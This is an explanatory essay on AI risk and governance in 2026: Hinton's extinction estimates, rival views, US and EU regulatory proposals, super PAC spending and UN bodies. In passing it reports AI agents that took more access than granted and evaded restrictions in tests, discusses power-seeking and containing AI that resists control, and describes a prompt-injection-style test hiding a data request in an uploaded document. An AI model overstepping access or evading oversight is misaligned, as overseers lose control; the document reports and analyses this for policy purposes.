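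There is no reliable public total for spending on AI safety, but a hypothetical figure shows how much its share depends on the comparison. If the world spent $500 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that, according to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. It would be 2.6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development budget for the year, if the company spends as much in the second half of 2026 as the $9.74 billion that R&D World gives for the first. It would be far below 1 per cent of all investment in AI, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) projects will exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy this year.

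Hinton's figure is therefore probably too low for the leading companies and conferences, though it may be about right for the work he cares about most. Of the 55,794 papers that the three largest machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, 4.2 per cent concerned safety of some kind. But only 664, or 1.2 per cent, dealt with training AI to do what people intend, supervising systems that are hard to check, detecting deception or containing an AI that resists control. Adding interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, raises the share to 2.4 per cent. These percentages don't show how much work would be enough, because that depends on how hard the problem is.

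### AI with built-in limits, and AI as a normal technology

LeCun thinks Hinton has misjudged both how powerful today's AI can become and how hard it will be to control. The interviewer at AI for Good, who had spoken to LeCun the day before, relayed his reasons. LeCun argues that language models learn mostly from text, cannot plan and have no "world model", an internal picture of how the world works that would let them predict the results of their actions. He also argues that they would turn against people only if somebody designed bad intentions into them.

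Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes AI that predicts the outcome of each possible action and chooses the one with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of the cost function permanently, so the system could not change that part through learning. The function would assign a high cost to harming someone and a low cost to completing the task. On this view, engineers can make AI safe by refining its design, as they do to make jet engines reliable.

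Hinton replied that AI is improving in every area where LeCun finds it lacking, and progress since then has favoured his view. His argument about subgoals also answers the point about bad intentions, since an agent could seek power in pursuit of a harmless goal. A fixed cost function helps only if it covers every serious harm, and engineers would have to specify those harms for a system that can think of actions they can't. In practice, the leading companies are mostly building agents out of language models, a design LeCun rejects, so his safeguards would not protect anyone from those agents.

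Safer designs are still a reasonable hope. Bengio was about as alarmed as Hinton for years, but *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his own new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". His organisation, LawZero, is working on AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. He is evidently not relying on this work alone, because in October he and Hinton signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can hack.

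Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the idea of AI as a superior being. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. A new model has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also think that power, meaning the ability to change the world, is a better thing to measure than intelligence, and that people can decide how much of it to hand over. People can limit an AI's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous machinery. Perfect alignment would be unnecessary with such controls, they argue, and a system that took its instructions to absurd extremes would fail at simple jobs long before anybody trusted it with important ones.

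The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Slow adoption in hospitals and ministries offers little reassurance if AI advances fastest inside the companies that make it, where there are no cautious customers to slow it down. Those companies gave their agents wide access early, and some agents then took more than they had been given. But the computing bottleneck Tadepalli described is the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Several of the incidents were also failures of ordinary security, which suggests that standard precautions would have prevented them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong as long as AI gets power only when people grant it, but Hinton worries about AI that can persuade or outwit those people.

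### A 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction

Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but the period varies. In July 2025 he agreed to 20 per cent in 20 years, while Lichtenberg gives 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. If the danger were the same every year, the annual risk would be

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*),

where *P* is the chance over the whole period and *n* the number of years. At 20 per cent in 20 years it is 1.1 per cent a year. At 10 per cent in 30 years it is 0.35 per cent, less than a third as much.

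Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered, according to Constantin, that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Researchers can estimate the risk of a bus crash, with a margin of error, by counting journeys and crashes, and they can improve the estimate by counting more journeys. They cannot estimate the risk of human extinction this way because it has never happened. Hinton's number expresses how strongly he believes something, and he has said that such figures are "all just gut feelings".

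A belief can still be reasonable when it isn't based on counted cases, and evidence can change it. Researchers can measure how often agents evade restrictions in tests and whether the rate falls as models improve. Estimating the chance of extinction from those measurements requires several more guesses, on which well-informed people differ. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy because they are based on neither comparable past events nor a tested theory.

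Huang is right about where the number came from, and Hinton is right that it would be alarming if it were even roughly correct. The bus comparison cannot show that the number is correct, but it does show that the decision may not require a precise one, since most people would also refuse a bus with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. But a passenger can wait for the next bus, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean giving up its benefits, and anyone who gave it up alone would still be exposed to whatever other people built.

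## Hinton's argument that regulation is a steering wheel and not a brake

If anyone makes companies take more care over superintelligent AI, it will probably be governments, and Hinton used part of his speech to attack the case against letting them regulate it. According to AFP's story in Digital Journal, he said that huge investments were going into convincing the public that regulating AI means slowing progress. He said opponents treat unregulated AI as an accelerator and regulation as a brake, and he answered by comparing unregulated AI to a car with no steering wheel.

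The opponents treat speed as the only thing about AI that a government can change, so they think every rule slows progress. Hinton argues that a government can also change AI's direction, so a rule could make AI safer or more useful without slowing it down. He doesn't reject brakes, but he ranks them below steering in his remark about the hill, which only Okic reports.

The UN News headline, which uses the phrase "apply the brakes", therefore attributes to Hinton something close to the view he was arguing against. The headline writer evidently approves of braking, unlike the opponents of regulation, but both see regulation as a brake.

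The comparison works only if some ways of building AI are safer than others but about as useful, and if regulators can tell which ones they are. It also assumes that changing direction barely slows development. Drivers often have to brake before a corner, because doubling a car's speed quadruples the radius of the tightest turn it can make. If AI advances so fast that nobody can study one model before the next arrives, regulators may have to slow it down before they can steer it.

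### Steering, braking and speed limits

Whether a real rule steers or brakes depends on how it changes what a company would otherwise have done. A steering rule leads the company to build a different system or to build it in a different way, while a braking rule leads it to release the same system later or never. A speed limit caps how much more capable a company's systems may become in a given time.

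Delays and speed limits are easy to confuse, but their costs grow differently. Suppose AI's capability rises by *g* points a year on some scale. A rule that holds back every release by *d* years leaves the public with models that are

*g* × *d* points behind,

however long the rule lasts. A cap of *c* points a year leaves them

(*g* − *c*) × *t* points behind after *t* years.

If *g* is 10 points a year, a three-month delay reduces total progress by 2.5 points, whether measured after one year or five. A cap of 8 points a year reduces it by 2 points after one year and 10 after five. A mild speed limit can therefore eventually reduce progress more than a long delay.

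The formula for delays assumes that developers keep working on the next model while the last one waits for approval. This assumption is less reliable than it used to be, because AI now does much of the research at leading companies. If a rule also stops a company from using the unapproved model internally, the next model will be late too, and the delays will add up much as they do under a speed limit.

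### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much else they would do.

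| Measure | Proposal | Main effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent organisations | FRONTIER, MONITOR | Steers and delays |
| Evaluation by government staff inside the company | SAFE | Steers and delays |
| Government-set safety standards | SAFE, but not FRONTIER | Steers |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE | Steers |
| Approval before any release | MONITOR | Brakes |
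| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | Brakes |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE | Speed limit |

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Without binding federal standards, it would mostly produce information. California already has a law of this type, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. Disclosure steers a company only if somebody reacts to it, such as a customer who buys elsewhere or an insurer that raises the premium.

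In September, a coalition of more than twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for enforceable government standards and compulsory independent audits. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the letter asked for. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, wrote the draft with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It is also the only one of the three that would let the regulator hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The regulator could also limit what goes into developing models and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

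Such a limit could slow progress immediately. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed, a cap at the earlier pace would halve the current speed. The limit would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed scale of capability. Computing power is easier to measure, but in Tadepalli's model extra AI labour speeds up research even without more computing power, so a cap on chips alone would not keep the pace constant. A separate bill would direct the government's AI centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

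Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies would therefore face the brake long before most of the steering, which is awkward for anyone who shares Hinton's preference. If Anthropic kept up its present pace, it would make as much progress on well-specified tasks in those 18 months as it previously made in three years.

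### Rules that do both

A required safety test shows where the classification breaks down. Suppose it takes six weeks, and one model in five fails and needs another three months of work. The average delay is

1.5 + (0.2 × 3) = 2.1 months.

The test has only delayed the release of four of the five models, but it has changed the fifth and presumably made it safer. However, a developer who knows about the test may design every model to pass it. The test then steers all five, even though it appears only to delay them. Nobody can tell from the text of a law which outcome will happen.

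Liability can also either steer or brake. A developer who must pay for harm has reason to spend up to the amount of expected damage that a precaution would prevent. If a precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it is worth up to $10 million. This steers the developer towards safety, but a company that found no affordable precaution might cancel the product, in which case liability would act as a brake. Liability is also a weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. A developer with $500 million to lose would spend at most $2.5 million on the same precaution, and lawsuits would be impossible after the catastrophe Hinton fears most.

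A power to block models can be broad or nearly useless, depending on what triggers it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An algorithm that wrongly cut off thousands of benefit claimants would not qualify. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

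Some supporters of regulation do call it a brake. The Office of Rep. Lieu quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, in support of a bill for an emergency "kill switch", as saying that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He means that nobody would drive fast without a way to stop, and that customers will not trust AI with important work until somebody can switch it off. This may be a better reply to opponents than Hinton's, because it does not require denying that a rule can slow things down.

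### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly steers AI development. It bans a short list of uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It classes other uses as "high-risk", including AI that helps decide who is entitled to public benefits, marks exams or screens job applicants. The makers of these systems must manage risks, check the training data and design the system so that a person can oversee it. These uses are close to the subjects of the Geneva conference, so this part of the Act matters more for social development than anything in the American proposals.

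The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Developers do not need a regulator's approval before release, which the MONITOR Act would require. The AI Act's duties began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

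Most of the high-risk rules, which would do the steering in Hinton's metaphor, were also due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Data protection law would still apply to a benefits office during any delay, but the office could introduce a system like Amsterdam's before the Act's more specific duties took effect.

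### Hinton's own call for a brake

In October 2025, six months before the Geneva speech, Hinton signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Such a ban would be a hard brake on development.

Hinton can consistently want to steer AI in general and to stop one kind of AI that nobody yet knows how to control, just as a driver steers on most roads and brakes at a cliff. His remark about the hill leaves room for this, and the letter he and Bengio signed in October 2026, asking for containment standards, is closer to steering. But this makes his reply to the opponents narrower than it sounded, because although they are wrong that all regulation is a brake, he does want one for the most ambitious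 part of what the leading companies are doing.

His view has also changed. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training larger models, because he thought Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped. That difficulty remains, since the 2025 statement calls for a prohibition without specifying who would enforce it or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

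A legislator who wants to turn the statement into law must also define superintelligence before it exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason objected that this would criminalise AI already in use. A narrower definition might fail to cover the system people were worried about. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that month that senators did not expect the Sanders proposal or two rival AI bills to advance.

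### Money against regulation

Hinton's claim about huge investments is easier to check than most of his speech, because American campaign groups must report much of their spending. The main groups are super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, before Hinton spoke, with commitments of more than $100 million. Its money comes largely from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

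Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation, received $20 million from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) tracked both networks' spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. About 42 per cent of that, $21.3 million, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. He lost in June, but told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

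Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had by then gone to closely contested races in that election. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, the public record does not reliably show who paid for what.

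Hinton's claim holds for the amount of money. The $21.3 million is certainly huge for a single congressional primary, although the $50.7 million is only about a tenth of 1 per cent of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing for 2026, so the industry could afford far more. His claim that the money is meant to convince the public is less certain, because much election spending has a different aim. A network can use advertisements about immigration to defeat a lawmaker who favours regulation, and other legislators will still see the risk of supporting it.

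Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. It also reports that Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and many of these Republicans would probably have lost whoever funded them. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although pro-safety groups did well.

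If companies did try to convince Americans that slowing AI would be a mistake, they have so far failed. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by Transformer in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Voters may support slowing AI more than Hinton's opponents assumed, and perhaps more than Hinton assumed when he took care to call regulation a steering wheel and not a brake.

### Do rules protect the largest companies?

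Compliance has fixed costs. If evaluations, lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 million spends 10 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep out smaller rivals. Venture capitalists own shares in those smaller rivals, which gives them a less cynical reason to oppose regulation.

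The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Few start-ups could pay for one, though more will as chips get cheaper. The bill therefore tied its heavier duties to a company's spending on AI development over three years. The Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, argued that this would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

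Spending is a better basis for a threshold than sales. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. That draft might not have covered Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product to sell. Thresholds still leave the largest companies with an advantage over those just above the line, but they protect most of the businesses that the objection is about.

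### Writing rules before anyone knows the risks

Critics of early regulation argue that harms are hard to foresee, which is the half of the Collingridge dilemma that Li passed over. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later as the technology advanced. A government that steers early may steer in the wrong direction, and laws are slow to change.

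The tools are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If a legislature requires such tests anyway, companies may learn to pass bad ones, and the results could reassure people who should still be worried.

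This is a good argument against writing detailed technical tests into statute. It is weaker against incident reporting or liability, because neither requires legislators to foresee how a model will fail. Waiting also limits what regulators can learn, since they learn least about systems they have no right to inspect. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, answers that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". However, that adaptability gives the regulator a lot of discretion to change rules quickly, including for political reasons. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the government's AI centre, which is nominally independent within the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

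### Rival countries

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI. The size of that risk depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of their nearest foreign rivals, and both sides advance by 10 points a year. A six-week test before public release would cut the lead in released models to four and a half months, where it would stay. A cap on progress of 8 points a year, obeyed only by the Americans, would eliminate the lead in two and a half years. Rules that steer development may not reduce the lead at all, and an agent that respects its limits could well be easier to sell abroad.

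The administration's own conduct weakens its argument, because officials evidently thought the country could tolerate some brake on AI development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

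Competition remains a strong objection to a speed limit or a ban that one country adopts alone. Many people in the industry accept this, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Countries that agreed to a common pace would still need a way to check that the others were complying, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a product on sale.

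## What the conference decided and where UN decisions on AI are made

Countries would probably need a treaty to hold each other to a common pace of AI development, and only governments can make treaties. UNRISD, a research institute, and WDTA, an NGO, could not have made one at their April 2026 conference even if every participant had agreed. It is fairer to judge the conference by the lesser results that such organizations can produce.

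A governance outcome is a result of a meeting that can guide conduct after the meeting ends. The main kinds differ in who can adopt them and whom they bind.

| Outcome | Who can adopt it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments | Countries that ratify it | The Council of Europe's convention on AI |
| UN resolution | Member states in a UN body | Mostly the UN itself | General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
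| Declaration | Anyone willing to sign | Nobody in law | The Hamburg declaration on AI, June 2025 |
| Voluntary standard | Any standards organisation | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | WDTA's AI STR series |
| Research agenda | Researchers and funders | Nobody | The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research |

UN resolutions passed outside the Security Council are generally recommendations to governments, but UN officials must carry out the parts addressed to them. A declaration works mainly through embarrassment, because a signatory that violates it has broken a public promise. A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice if buyers such as hospitals refuse software that lacks the certificate.

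### What came out of the conference

Neither AFP nor Okic reports that UNRISD or WDTA issued a declaration, a standard or a research agenda in their own names, though they could have. The United Nations registration page lists only a title, a date, a venue and a contact address. No summary, call to action or publication from either organiser has been found in English or Chinese, and there is no sign of a later edition.

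The conference has no known governance outcome, because a text can't guide people who are unable to find it. The organisers may have emailed a summary to participants, and UNRISD may yet use what it heard in its research. UNRISD has about nine staff and could easily have fallen behind on updating its website.

Similar meetings have done better. In 2025, a UN day on virtual worlds issued a call listing priorities, some of them written as proposals for the social development summit in Qatar later that year. ITU lists UNRISD among the event's many co-organisers. In June 2025, the Hamburg Sustainability Conference launched the declaration in the table. Its signatories promised, among other things, to invest in skills and protect the integrity of information, according to *Governments, Stakeholders Endorse Responsible AI for SDGs*, an article from IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings.

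WDTA released its standard for testing AI agents at the organisers' own consultation in July 2025. WDTA had written the standard through its own task force, and nothing in its press release suggests that participants at the consultation amended or approved it.

### WDTA's AI STR standards

The agent standard is the fourth in the AI STR (Safety, Trust, Responsibility) series. The first two date from April 2024. The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) applies to products built on language models, such as a bank's chatbot, and its *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) applies to the models themselves. The third sets security requirements for a product's supply chain, meaning the outside models, data and software that go into it.

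In general, certification means that somebody tests a product against one of these standards and a buyer can see that it passed. The first standard covers a product layer by layer, according to *Building Guardrails for Generative AI* (Huang, 2024), a conference talk by one of its developers. The layers include the choice of model, the databases it draws on, prompt handling, any further training, the responses and security during use, each with its own test methods. For instance, a tester might ask the bank's chatbot for another customer's records, then try again with the request hidden inside an uploaded document.

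WDTA's standards and testing are voluntary. In 2025 Li described the testing as "clear, enforceable", but WDTA has no power over a company that never applies for a certificate. The 2024 standards are also not UN standards. Each is labelled a "WDTA norm" and the property of WDTA, which forbids any use of the text without written permission. The ITU, a UN agency, sets international technology standards, and its members include nearly every government. Its standards are mostly voluntary too, but they have the authority of a process open to all those governments.

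Evidence of adoption is slight. In July 2025, TechNode Global carried a statement from WDTA that pilot certifications were under way in finance and health care and that the Asia-Pacific region would come next. The statement named no company, and no certificate holder has been publicly identified since. BestHub's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard* reports support from a security director at Ant Group, who said that risks are hard to quantify without a common test. This shows that a large company is interested, but not that banks and hospitals use the standard.

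WDTA has also tried to get governments to back the programme. Its *Digital Identity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of its side event at the Summit of the Future, recommends international standards "through programs like" AI STR certification. The summary lists Hungary, Gambia and the CSTD among the event's organisers, but the CSTD's 2026 resolutions do not mention AI STR.

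Even wide adoption would not address most of the conference's subject. Security testers mainly look for ways an attacker or a malfunction could make a system misbehave, so a system could pass a good security test and still treat people unfairly. Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged welfare applicants even though nobody was attacking it and the software was working as designed.

### The Commission on Science and Technology for Development

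The CSTD's 29th session, on the theme "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence", opened the day before the conference and closed three days after it. The commission can debate, advise and draft resolutions, but its parent body, the Economic and Social Council, must approve the drafts.

The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development adopted two drafts on 24 April 2026, according to its *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). One reviews progress since the World Summit on the Information Society, and the other covers science and technology for development. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the previous year's version of the first on 29 July 2025. No record of the council's decision on the 2026 drafts has been found, so they are best treated as recommendations from the commission.

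The second draft encourages governments to consider 24 actions, from foresight exercises to recycling electronic waste, but sets no deadlines. The first requests specific work from UN bodies by specific dates. For example, an ITU-led task force is to present proposals for financing digital development in poorer countries at the commission's 2027 session. The text also calls on companies to respect human rights, but the commission would not penalize a company that ignored this.

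On AI, the first draft encourages partnerships that would give developing countries access to open models, training data and computing power. It also says countries cannot all take a fair part in the digital economy without "efforts to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This goes further than anything in press accounts of the conference, where participants expressed concern about large companies' data. The commission will return to data at its next session, from 19 to 23 April 2027, under the theme "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship".

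### The Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, created two bodies for AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence but cannot make rules. It has 40 members, and Ressa and Bengio co-chair it.

At the Panel's first in-person meeting, in Madrid on 22 April, Ressa said its task was to provide an independent and authoritative assessment of how AI is shaping societies. She also warned of "narrative warfare", in which people use AI to create and widely spread falsehoods, weakening courts and the media until corruption goes unpunished. Her warning concerned democracy, while the conference had dealt mainly with work and public services.

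The Panel presented its preliminary report on 6 July. According to IISD, the report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. *3 conferences, 3 contrasts*, an account by WACC, a network that campaigns for communication rights, says the report also found major gains in science, health and education, but growing abuse, especially of women, girls and journalists, and risks to reliable information.

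All 40 members agreed on the text. Ressa told the July meeting that consensus "means you move to the centre", which made the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government can't easily dismiss a report as one faction's opinion when 40 experts from different countries all accept it. But requiring consensus also means that a well-supported warning may be left out because a few members doubt it, so a danger the report doesn't mention may still be serious.

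### The Global Dialogue

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation, "share best practices and lessons learned" and help close digital divides. Governments can use the Dialogue to find common ground, but they would need to negotiate a binding agreement separately.

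CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, or about five in six UN members. António Guterres called AI an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent", and set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

The main written result is a summary by the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four "areas of emerging convergence" that they observed:

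- AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can build, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

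Few governments would object to any of the four areas, which is probably why the co-chairs could list them. In April, López had hoped that the process would bring tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a UN roadmap with priorities in sequence. The co-chairs' list has no order of priority, deadline or budget. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for governments to carry out existing commitments with financing and measurable progress.

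The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, and it will draw on the Panel's next annual report.

### Did the conference influence any of these bodies?

A later text citing the conference, or a delegate's account of taking a proposal from it to another meeting, would make its influence easy to document, but neither has come to light. The CSTD's report covers proceedings in the same building that week but doesn't mention the conference or its organisers. Peter Major, who might have been a link between the two, is no longer listed among the commission's vice-chairs.

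Participants at the conference wanted transparent, accountable and rights-based governance. Similarly, one of the Dialogue's four themes in July was human rights, subtitled "transparency, accountability and human oversight". The United Nations page on the themes links this theme to clauses of resolution 79/325, which was adopted eight months before the conference, so if anyone borrowed the wording, it was more likely the conference's participants.

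The timing makes it harder to rule out the conference as a source of the CSTD's sentence on market power, which the commission adopted three days later. But UNCTAD, the commission's secretariat, had already warned about concentration in its April 2025 report. The same ideas were also circulating widely that week. On the day of the conference, Anita Gurumurthy told the CSTD that technology needs institutions that advance human rights and give the public a say in its direction, according to IT for Change. Similar language in a July document would therefore not be enough to show that it came from the conference or from any of these other sources.

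Five civil society coalitions responded to the Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which comes closest to the conference's subject. They warn that AI is changing welfare and health care in the global South "faster than institutions can monitor", and that people often have no clear way to challenge a decision. They want compulsory minimum accuracy levels for different groups of people wherever AI is used in social protection, medicine or the courts. Given Amsterdam's experience, such a rule would have to specify which type of error it limits. This is similar to the agenda Okic describes from April, but the coalitions could easily have reached it without the conference.

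Hinton is a possible personal link between the conference and the Panel, because he and Bengio have worked on the same problems for decades. But a passage in a Panel report that resembled Hinton's speech would be little evidence of the conference's influence, since Bengio did not need the conference to learn those ideas.

### Are non-binding meetings worth holding?

The best evidence in their favour is the history of the Panel and the Dialogue. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that included a commitment to create both. The Assembly set them up less than a year later. By July 2026, less than two years after the Compact, both were working and ministers were listening to the Panel's findings.

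Governments also behave as if the wording of non-binding texts matters, presumably because they expect it to be quoted later. Brazil objected to language in the CSTD's second draft that limited technology transfer by companies and countries to "voluntary" or "mutually agreed" terms, since such terms let the technology's owners refuse. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the digital gap between women and men.

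Smaller meetings can also start practical work. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a day of talks among 180 people at the Palais des Nations on 8 July 2026. The UN human rights office's technology project and BSR, a network that advises companies, launched joint work there on building human rights checks into the design of AI products. It is too early to know whether this work will improve any products.

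The April conference's only clear benefit was publicity. An international news agency reported on it because of Hinton's speech, and few UN meetings on social policy get such coverage. However, the publicity was mostly about Hinton's subjects and hardly at all about pensions or child benefits.

Critics complain that there are too many such meetings and that too little happens in them. WACC found the Global Dialogue full of speeches but saw no sign, "at this initial stage", of a real exchange with powerful people. The five coalitions called it an important start, but they too found few chances for governments and other participants to talk directly. They also reported that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little say and that discussion of human rights was uneven. They want the Dialogue to lay the basis for binding standards of public accountability, which goes far beyond its mandate to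 exchange views.

The calendar supports the complaint about numbers. On 7 July the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society were all in session in Geneva, so a ministry with one AI specialist had to miss at least two of them. AI for Good also charged most people admission for the first time. On 21 September the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* filled the working day in New York, and *Digital@UNGA 2026* (Roberts, Zakhozhyi and Lao, 2026) describes another UN digital event there that evening.

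The April conference had the same problem on a smaller scale. While its participants discussed their worries about a few companies holding data, CSTD delegates spent part of the day in the same building at their own working group on data governance. The timing may have helped people meet informally, but it also gave the diplomats best placed to use the conference's ideas a good reason to miss part of it.

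In its draft, the CSTD repeatedly asks UN agencies to avoid this duplication, but the joint road map it proposes for doing so, and the annual report on that road map, would add more process. The coalitions' remedies would add more too. They suggest that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult people at another UN meeting, the Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi in December.

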